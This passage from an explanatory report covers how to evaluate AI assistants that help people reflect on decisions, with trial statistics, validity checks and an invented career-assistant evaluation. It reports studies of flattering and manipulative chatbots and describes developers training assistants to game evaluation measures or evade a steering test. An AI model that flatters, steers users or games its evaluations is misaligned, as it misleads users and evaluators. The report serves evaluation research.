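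Results for chatbots are mixed. In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) assigned 125 patients with pelvic floor or urinary problems to use ChatGPT before their appointment, after it or not at all. Decisional conflict was low in all three groups and didn't differ between them, immediately or three months later. In *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026) report preliminary results from 51 patients with arthritis of the hip or knee. Those who had talked to a chatbot scored 8.3 for feeling unclear about their values, compared with 22.6 for the others.

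The smallest trial found the largest differences. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) gave 15 cancer survivors a chatbot built on GPT-4 that explained genetic testing and could order a kit. Another 13 received a letter recommending an appointment. Six months later, the chatbot group scored about 20 points lower on both decisional conflict and regret, but knowledge was almost identical, at 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10. This reverses the Cochrane pattern. The chatbot probably didn't lower conflict and regret by improving people's reasoning. It told users that testing was "highly recommended", and 11 of the 15 had the test, compared with one person in the other group. None of the 11 had a clearly harmful result, and Tundealao and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance probably contributed to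 the lower scores.

### Calculating the number of people

A trial is more likely to detect a benefit when the benefit is larger and more people take part. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A result is significant at the usual level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all trials would fall short by chance. Adding another 0.84 standard errors brings the success rate up to 80%, so the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is

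$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

For *d* = 0.1, this is about 1,570 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

For percentages, the calculation is similar:

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so an evaluator should plan for about 390 per group. The effects found so far would need very different numbers:

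| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Informed choices that fit values rise from 30% to 52.5% | 75 |
| Decisional conflict falls by *d* = 0.2 | 390 |
| Choices that don't fit values fall from 20% to 16% | 1,450 |
| Regret falls by 1.23 points, with a standard deviation of 20 | 4,150 |

The first row uses the Cochrane result, which comes mostly from trials that compared decision aids with weak alternatives. The second and third rows use the effects that Witteman and colleagues found for values exercises, often in comparison with other ways of helping people consider their values. The last row uses the Cochrane estimate of the effect on regret, which may be zero.

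A reflection aid tested against a written form will probably have one of the smaller effects in the table. The AI career coach beat a questionnaire by *d* = 0.08 on goal progress, and most differences between the career-reflection agent and journaling were below a tenth of a standard deviation. An evaluator who expects effects this small needs at least 1,570 people in each group.

These numbers count people who finish the trial. Schimpf and colleagues analysed 62% of the people they had randomly assigned, and at that rate an evaluator would have to recruit about 630 per group to end up with 390. Losses can be much larger when people use an app at home. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Google researchers randomly assigned 5,960 adults to an agent that helped them prepare for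 a doctor's appointment or to a plainer chatbot built on the same model. The researchers analysed 802 of them. People completed surveys after 460 conversations, and they felt prepared after 73.8% of those with the agent and 57.0% of those with the plainer chatbot. Two weeks later, the researchers had follow-up reports on only 95 conversations, including 22 from the plainer chatbot group.

Measuring people before the trial can reduce the number of participants needed. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score removes 36% of the unexplained variation and reduces the required sample from 1,570 to about 1,000 per group. The evaluator has to weigh this reduction against the risk that the first questionnaire itself prompts reflection.

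### What a trial of 60 to 200 people can show

Many studies of reflection aids have between 60 and 200 participants. Divided into two equal groups, 60 people give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.72, and 200 people an effect of 0.40. For percentages, a trial of 200 could reliably detect a rise from 40% to about 60%. The AI trials have similar limits:

| Trial | People per group | Smallest *d* detectable with 80% power | Decisional conflict, with and without AI help |
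|---|---|---|---|
| Tundealao and colleagues | 15 and 13 | 1.06 | 33 and 53 |
| Lum and colleagues | about 25 | 0.78 | 8 and 23 (unclear values only) |
| Wood and colleagues | about 42 | 0.61 | no significant difference |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | 101 and 100 | 0.40 | 1.0 and 3.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 185 and 182 | 0.29 | 49 and 55 |

The ChatGPT result therefore doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on decisional conflict. If the true effect were *d* = 0.2, a trial with 42 people per group would usually miss it. The knee trial had enough people to detect a moderate effect, but patients in both groups had almost no decisional conflict left to reduce.

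Significant results from small trials also exaggerate the effect. With 30 people per group, a difference must be at least half a standard deviation to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, only about 12% of such trials will produce a significant result, and their estimates of the benefit will be at least 2.5 times the true effect. With 100 per group, about 29% will produce one, and their estimates will be at least 1.4 times the true effect. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will see small trials that all seem to show a substantial benefit.

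A study of 60 people can still show whether the assistant follows its instructions and whether users finish the session and understand the questionnaires. If it reports a confidence interval, it can also rule out very large benefits or harms.

Several small trials can be combined if they measure the same thing. The 22 trials behind the Cochrane result on regret had about 170 people each, too few for a single trial to detect a small effect, but their combined results make a reduction of more than about 3 points unlikely. Sixteen trials of 200 people would together have enough participants to detect a difference of *d* = 0.1 between a reflection aid and a written form. The teams would first have to agree on the questions and the comparison.

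## Combining the measures into a verdict

Combining trials makes each result more precise, but an evaluator of Ruth's assistant could still get a dozen precise results that disagree. Users might feel surer, know no more than before and regret their choices slightly less. The evaluator has to decide which scores to believe before reaching an overall verdict.

### Checking a measure without an answer key

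A score has construct validity if it reflects the quality it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to check this when no existing measure is good enough to serve as the standard. Researchers predict what the quality should and shouldn't correlate with, then check whether the scores fit those predictions. In one of the paper's made-up examples, people who score high on an anxiety test also sweat more when told they have failed an exam. Their scores have almost no correlation with their career aims, so the test is unlikely to be measuring ambition instead.

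An evaluator can treat a questionnaire about value clarity in the same way. People who are clear about their values should make consistent trade-offs and be able to explain them a week later. Praise from a chatbot shouldn't by itself raise anyone's score. If these predictions fail, either the questionnaire or the evaluator's idea of clarity is wrong. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do this work, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Nobody knows how valid most informed-choice questionnaires are either.

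Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a check that fits in one table. Researchers measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and correlate all the scores. Measures of one quality should agree even when the methods differ, and they should agree less with measures of other qualities. Here is an invented example, in which people rate themselves after the session and also take two tests:

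| | Feels informed | Feels clear about values | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels clear about values | .70 | | |
| Quiz score | **.25** | .20 | |
| Consistency of trade-offs | .22 | **.15** | .10 |

The bold figures show how well two methods agree about the same quality. People who feel informed do slightly better on the quiz (.25), but people who feel clear about their values are hardly more consistent in their trade-offs (.15). Feeling clear is actually more closely related to the quiz score (.20), which measures something else by another method. The largest figure in the table, .70, is between two different qualities that people rated on the same questionnaire. Both ratings may mostly reflect how pleased people were with the session. (Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of correlations under every method, which takes at least three qualities.)

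Real tables often look like this. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Scoring with a language model can cause the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 AI models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (.275 against .138). If one language model scores both Ruth's reasons and her next decision, some of the agreement between the two scores may come from the scorer.

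### Why agreeing self-reports add little

If a company reports that its users felt clearer, surer, more satisfied and more in control, it may not have four separate pieces of evidence. If Ruth finishes the session in a good mood, she may tick high numbers on all four scales. She may also try to keep her answers consistent.

*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff et al., 2023) averages seven analyses of tables like the one above and attributes 24% of the variation in scores to the method and 41% to the quality being measured. It also compares correlations across published reviews, which were about 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when one person supplied both ratings as when two people did. Asking at different times helped less. Correlations from a single occasion were mostly 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as those from separate occasions, and slightly smaller for one type of comparison.

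Some researchers think this problem is exaggerated, and people do know things about themselves that others can't see. Even so, the company's four ratings are worth much less than they seem. If each correlates .70 with the others, averaging them removes only as much noise as averaging 1.3 unrelated ratings:

$$\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times .70} \approx 1.3$$

A quiz, a blind-scored explanation or a report from Ruth's sister would add more than a fifth scale.

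### Who chooses the measures

Even valid measures don't settle which qualities should count. Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2020) argue in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* that this choice always reflects someone's preferences. Unlike an inflamed appendix, which exists whether or not a doctor measures it, a decision aid's quality doesn't exist until someone picks the criteria and their weights. That person's preferences tend to suit their own interests, including their career and favourite theories as well as their income.

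Dowie and colleagues took published ratings of 23 decision aids for breast screening and replaced the 44 items of the best-known standard with five that they preferred. Only three aids passed this five-item version. One of the three fails the 44-item standard, partly because it has no policy on updates. Another aid meets the 44-item standard but failed the five-item version because it didn't explain well enough how its makers had selected the evidence.

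Researchers on both sides have declared financial interests. Sepucha and colleagues, who recommend measuring knowledge and congruence, declare that Sepucha receives a salary from a foundation that produces patient education programmes with a commercial partner. Dowie and Kaltoft, in *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, declare that Dowie has a financial interest in decision software. In a companion paper, Dowie and colleagues say they would rather judge an aid without testing knowledge, congruence or regret. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they are a good reason for evaluators to publish their own interests along with their choice of measures.

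No experiment can determine how much Ruth's independence matters compared with her knowledge, but that doesn't make all measures equally good. An experiment can test whether a flattering assistant would score well on a questionnaire, and people with very different priorities can agree to reject a measure that gives a high score to an assistant that helps nobody.

### Testing the measures against the four faulty assistants

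The table below gives predictions of how users of each faulty assistant would score compared with people who used a written form that asks about both sides of the decision. "Better" means the measure would wrongly favour the faulty assistant, and "worse" means it would detect the fault. The predictions are judgements based on how the measures work and on the trials so far.

| Measure | Flatters | Presses for a decision | Steers through its questions | Supplies ready-made reasons |
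|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | better | varies | better | better |
| Decisional conflict | better | better at first | better | better |
| Fit with values stated afterwards | better | better | better | better |
| Fit with values stated beforehand | same | same | varies | same |
| Knowledge quiz | same | same | same | same |
| Reasons given straight after the session | same | same | better | better |
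| Framing gap | better | better | better | better |
| Stability | better | better | better | better |
| Later endorsement | better | better | better | better |
| Endorsement after an account of the influence | varies | varies | varies | varies |
| Regret and wellbeing months later | varies | varies | varies | varies |
| Sense of ownership | better | varies | better | varies |
| Unaided second decision | same | same | same | varies |
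| Unaided reasons for and against, a week later | worse | worse | varies | worse |
| Opposite-leanings test | same | same | worse | same |

Nearly any assistant that leaves people more settled will score well on fit with values stated afterwards, the framing gap, stability and later endorsement, regardless of what settled them. The same is largely true of decisional conflict, although in the career trial, pressure was associated with more doubt by the end of the programme.

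The smallest set that catches all four assistants has two measures. Only the opposite-leanings test reliably catches steering, so it has to be included. It misses the other three faults, but asking for unaided reasons a week later should catch all of them. Users who spent the hour being praised or pushed will struggle to name the main consideration against their choice, and users who borrowed a reason will struggle to explain it. No single measure has "worse" in every column, so one is not enough. (The table leaves out the long-deliberation benchmark because of its cost.)

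These two tests are mainly safeguards. An assistant that did nothing would pass both, so the evaluator also needs at least one measure of the benefit the assistant's makers claim.

### Planting faulty assistants in the trial

The evaluator can test the table experimentally. Cronbach and Meehl recommend testing a measure by deliberately changing the thing it should detect. For a reflection aid, the evaluator would build the four faulty assistants, randomly assign some people to each, and see which scores rise. A correlation table can't replace this experiment, because a score that tracks clear thinking in people without an assistant may still rise when a chatbot flatters its users.

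Naveed and Fain (2026) did something close to this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested four versions of one AI model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and an ordinary one with no extra instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 get feedback from one on emails they had written.

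People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings didn't distinguish the ordinary version from the strongly flattering one, despite a 51-point gap in accuracy. Satisfaction therefore failed as a way to detect flattery. Certainty might have failed too, since people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

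Planted steering can also show whether reading transcripts is enough. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave a Google model a hidden goal, with or without instructions to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards instead. How often the model used those techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An evaluator who only counted suspicious turns could therefore pass an assistant that influenced people a lot, or fail one that didn't influence them.

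Planted assistants raise an ethical problem. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low and ended with a video explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. Ruth's evaluator could also plant a few bad turns in an otherwise sound conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on helping people notice manipulation, 10 of the 28 assistant turns each person saw were scripted to be manipulative.

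Planted faults are also cruder than natural ones. In Naveed and Fain's tests on one set of survey questions, the strongly flattering version agreed with users' stated views 89.5% of the time, but the ordinary version already agreed 71.7% of the time. A measure that detects the strong flattery might miss the ordinary kind, so the evaluator should plant mild faults as well as blatant ones.

### A complete evaluation

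Suppose a company says that its career assistant helps people choose in line with what matters to them and teaches them to decide better on their own. The figures here are invented. The evaluator recruits 3,200 people who are deciding whether to stay in their job, leave for another offer or negotiate a new role with their current employer, and randomly assigns 800 to each of four groups. One group uses the assistant, one uses a written form, one uses a version of the assistant biased towards leaving, and one uses a version biased towards staying. The evaluator tells people who used a biased version about the bias well before their deadlines.

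Before collecting any data, the evaluator publishes these rules:

- **Primary outcomes.** These are whether people's choices fit the values they stated beforehand, and how well they reason about a second decision a month later without help. The company may claim each benefit that is still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.
- **Vetoes.** The assistant fails if the 95% interval for the gap between the two leaning versions reaches 10 percentage points. It also fails if its users might be more than 10 points worse than the form's users at naming the main consideration against their choice, or more than half a point worse on the second decision.
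- **Supporting results.** The evaluator will report decisional conflict and the framing gap, but they can't earn a pass, because all four faulty assistants would probably improve them.

Without such rules, people can argue indefinitely about a mixed result like the career-reflection trial's, because Nepal and colleagues say the programme is meant to help people both explore careers and commit to one.

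The invented results are:

| Measure | Assistant | Written form | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice fits values stated beforehand | 48% | 36% | 12 points higher (7 to 17) |
| Reasoning on the second decision (0–10) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 higher (0.1 lower to 0.3 higher) |
| Can name the main consideration against their choice | 58% | 55% | 3 points higher (2 lower to 8 higher) |
| Decisional conflict (0–100) | 30 | 38 | 8 points lower (6 to 10) |
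| Framing gap | 12 points | 20 points | 8 points smaller (18 smaller to 2 larger) |

With the leaning versions, 57% and 43% of people chose to leave their jobs, a gap of 14 points (9 to 19).

The evaluator has two primary outcomes, so a false success by chance is more likely than with one. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect. Holm's method corrects for multiple tests by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Deflecting the Value Compass* made six comparisons of how widely people's value scores were spread. The third smallest p-value was .040, which looks significant, but multiplying it by four raised it to about .16. In the invented trial, the correction changes neither result. The p-value for fit with values is about one in a million, so it is still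 significant when doubled, and the p-value for the second decision is about .32, which was not significant even before the correction.

The company's claim about values holds, at least on this measure. Guessing among three options would match people's values a third of the time, so the form's 36% is very poor and the assistant's 48% is a real improvement. The second decision went about equally well in both groups, so the claim that people learn to decide alone fails, but there is also no sign of dependence.

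The assistant passes two vetoes but fails the one on steering, so its verdict under the published rules is a fail. At least 14 in every 100 people would have chosen differently about leaving if they had used the version that leans the other way. For each of them, at most one of the two choices can fit the values they stated beforehand.

The 14-point gap shows that changing the balance of the assistant's questions can alter what people do with their careers, and an update could introduce such a change by accident. The company could fairly object that nobody will ever use the leaning versions. Among users of the ordinary assistant, 52% chose to leave, against 49% of those who used the form, and that difference could easily be chance. A more lenient rule might let the company release the assistant on the condition that it repeats the comparison after every update, but the evaluator would have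 had to choose that rule before seeing the result.

The vetoes need no correction for multiple tests because the assistant has to pass all of them, so an extra veto can only make passing harder. The danger is that a good assistant may fail by chance. With 800 people per version, an assistant that couldn't be steered at all would fail the 10-point limit about 4% of the time. With 400 per version, it would fail almost 40% of the time.

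### Averaging everything into one index

Many evaluators would prefer a single number. Expressed in standard deviations, the invented benefits are 0.24 for fit with values, 0.40 for conflict, 0.16 for the framing gap, 0.06 for naming the main consideration and 0.05 for the second decision. Steering counts as −0.28. The average is

$$\frac{0.24 + 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.05 - 0.28}{6} \approx 0.11$$

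The assistant is a modest success by this index. The reduction in decisional conflict contributes most to the score, but nearly any bad assistant could achieve that. If the developer added enough flattery to reduce conflict by 16 points instead of 8, the index would rise to 0.17, even though the assistant would be just as easy to steer and no more helpful.

Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput point out in *Evaluations of Decision Support Tools Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* that giving every measure the same weight is still a choice of weights, though it may look neutral. Someone who cared 3.3 times as much about steering as about each of the other results would get a negative index from the same data. Vetoes depend on preferences too. The assistant would have passed if the evaluator had set the limit at 20 points instead of 10.

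A veto is useful because improvement on other measures can't override it. The medical standard that Dowie and colleagues criticise already works partly this way. A tool must meet six conditions to count as a decision aid and ten more to be certified, while the other 28 items are desirable but not required. Dowie and colleagues accept the distinction between required conditions and scores that can offset one another, although they would choose different items.

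An index is more useful for ranking assistants that have already cleared the vetoes, when a little more knowledge can reasonably make up for a little less certainty. Publishing the separate results lets a careers service apply its own weights. Dowie and Kaltoft describe a questionnaire, MyDecisionQuality, that goes further by asking each person to rate their decision on eight criteria and say how much each one matters. The result reflects each person's priorities, but a user whom the assistant has flattered could rate her decision highly on all eight.

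### When developers train on the measures

Reaching a verdict becomes harder once developers use the measures as training targets, because training can game a measure, deliberately or by accident, by raising the score without improving what it stands for. Training on user approval is an obvious risk. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again, even though the flattery had worsened their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering assistant, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one.

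Training can also make earlier evidence for a measure's validity stop applying. Suppose that, among people who use a written form, those who feel clear about their values make more consistent trade-offs. If a developer then rewards an assistant for making people feel clear, it may learn to end each session with a confident summary that makes users feel clear whether or not they are. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the correlation table and the planted-assistant tests with each newly trained version.

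Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar problem with intelligence tests, where coaching can raise pupils' scores. They argue that the test still measures something useful if coaching also improves schoolwork, but not if it improves only the scores. An evaluator can apply this by keeping a second measure of the same trait hidden from the developer. Suppose training the assistant raises the share of choices that fit people's values from 48% to 60%. The training probably helped if more people can also explain those choices unaided a week later, but if fewer can, the assistant has probably just learned to raise the first measure.

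The steering veto needs the same protection. A developer could train the assistant to ignore the instructions the test uses to create a leaning. The two versions would then behave identically in the test, even though the ordinary version still asks too much about salary. The evaluator should therefore create leanings in ways the developer hasn't seen.

Developers can overfit to a test without training on it. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good versions on 800 people each and releases the one with the highest share of choices that fit people's values. By luck alone, the winner's score will be about 3 percentage points too high on average. The evaluator should retest the chosen version on new people and base the verdict on that result.
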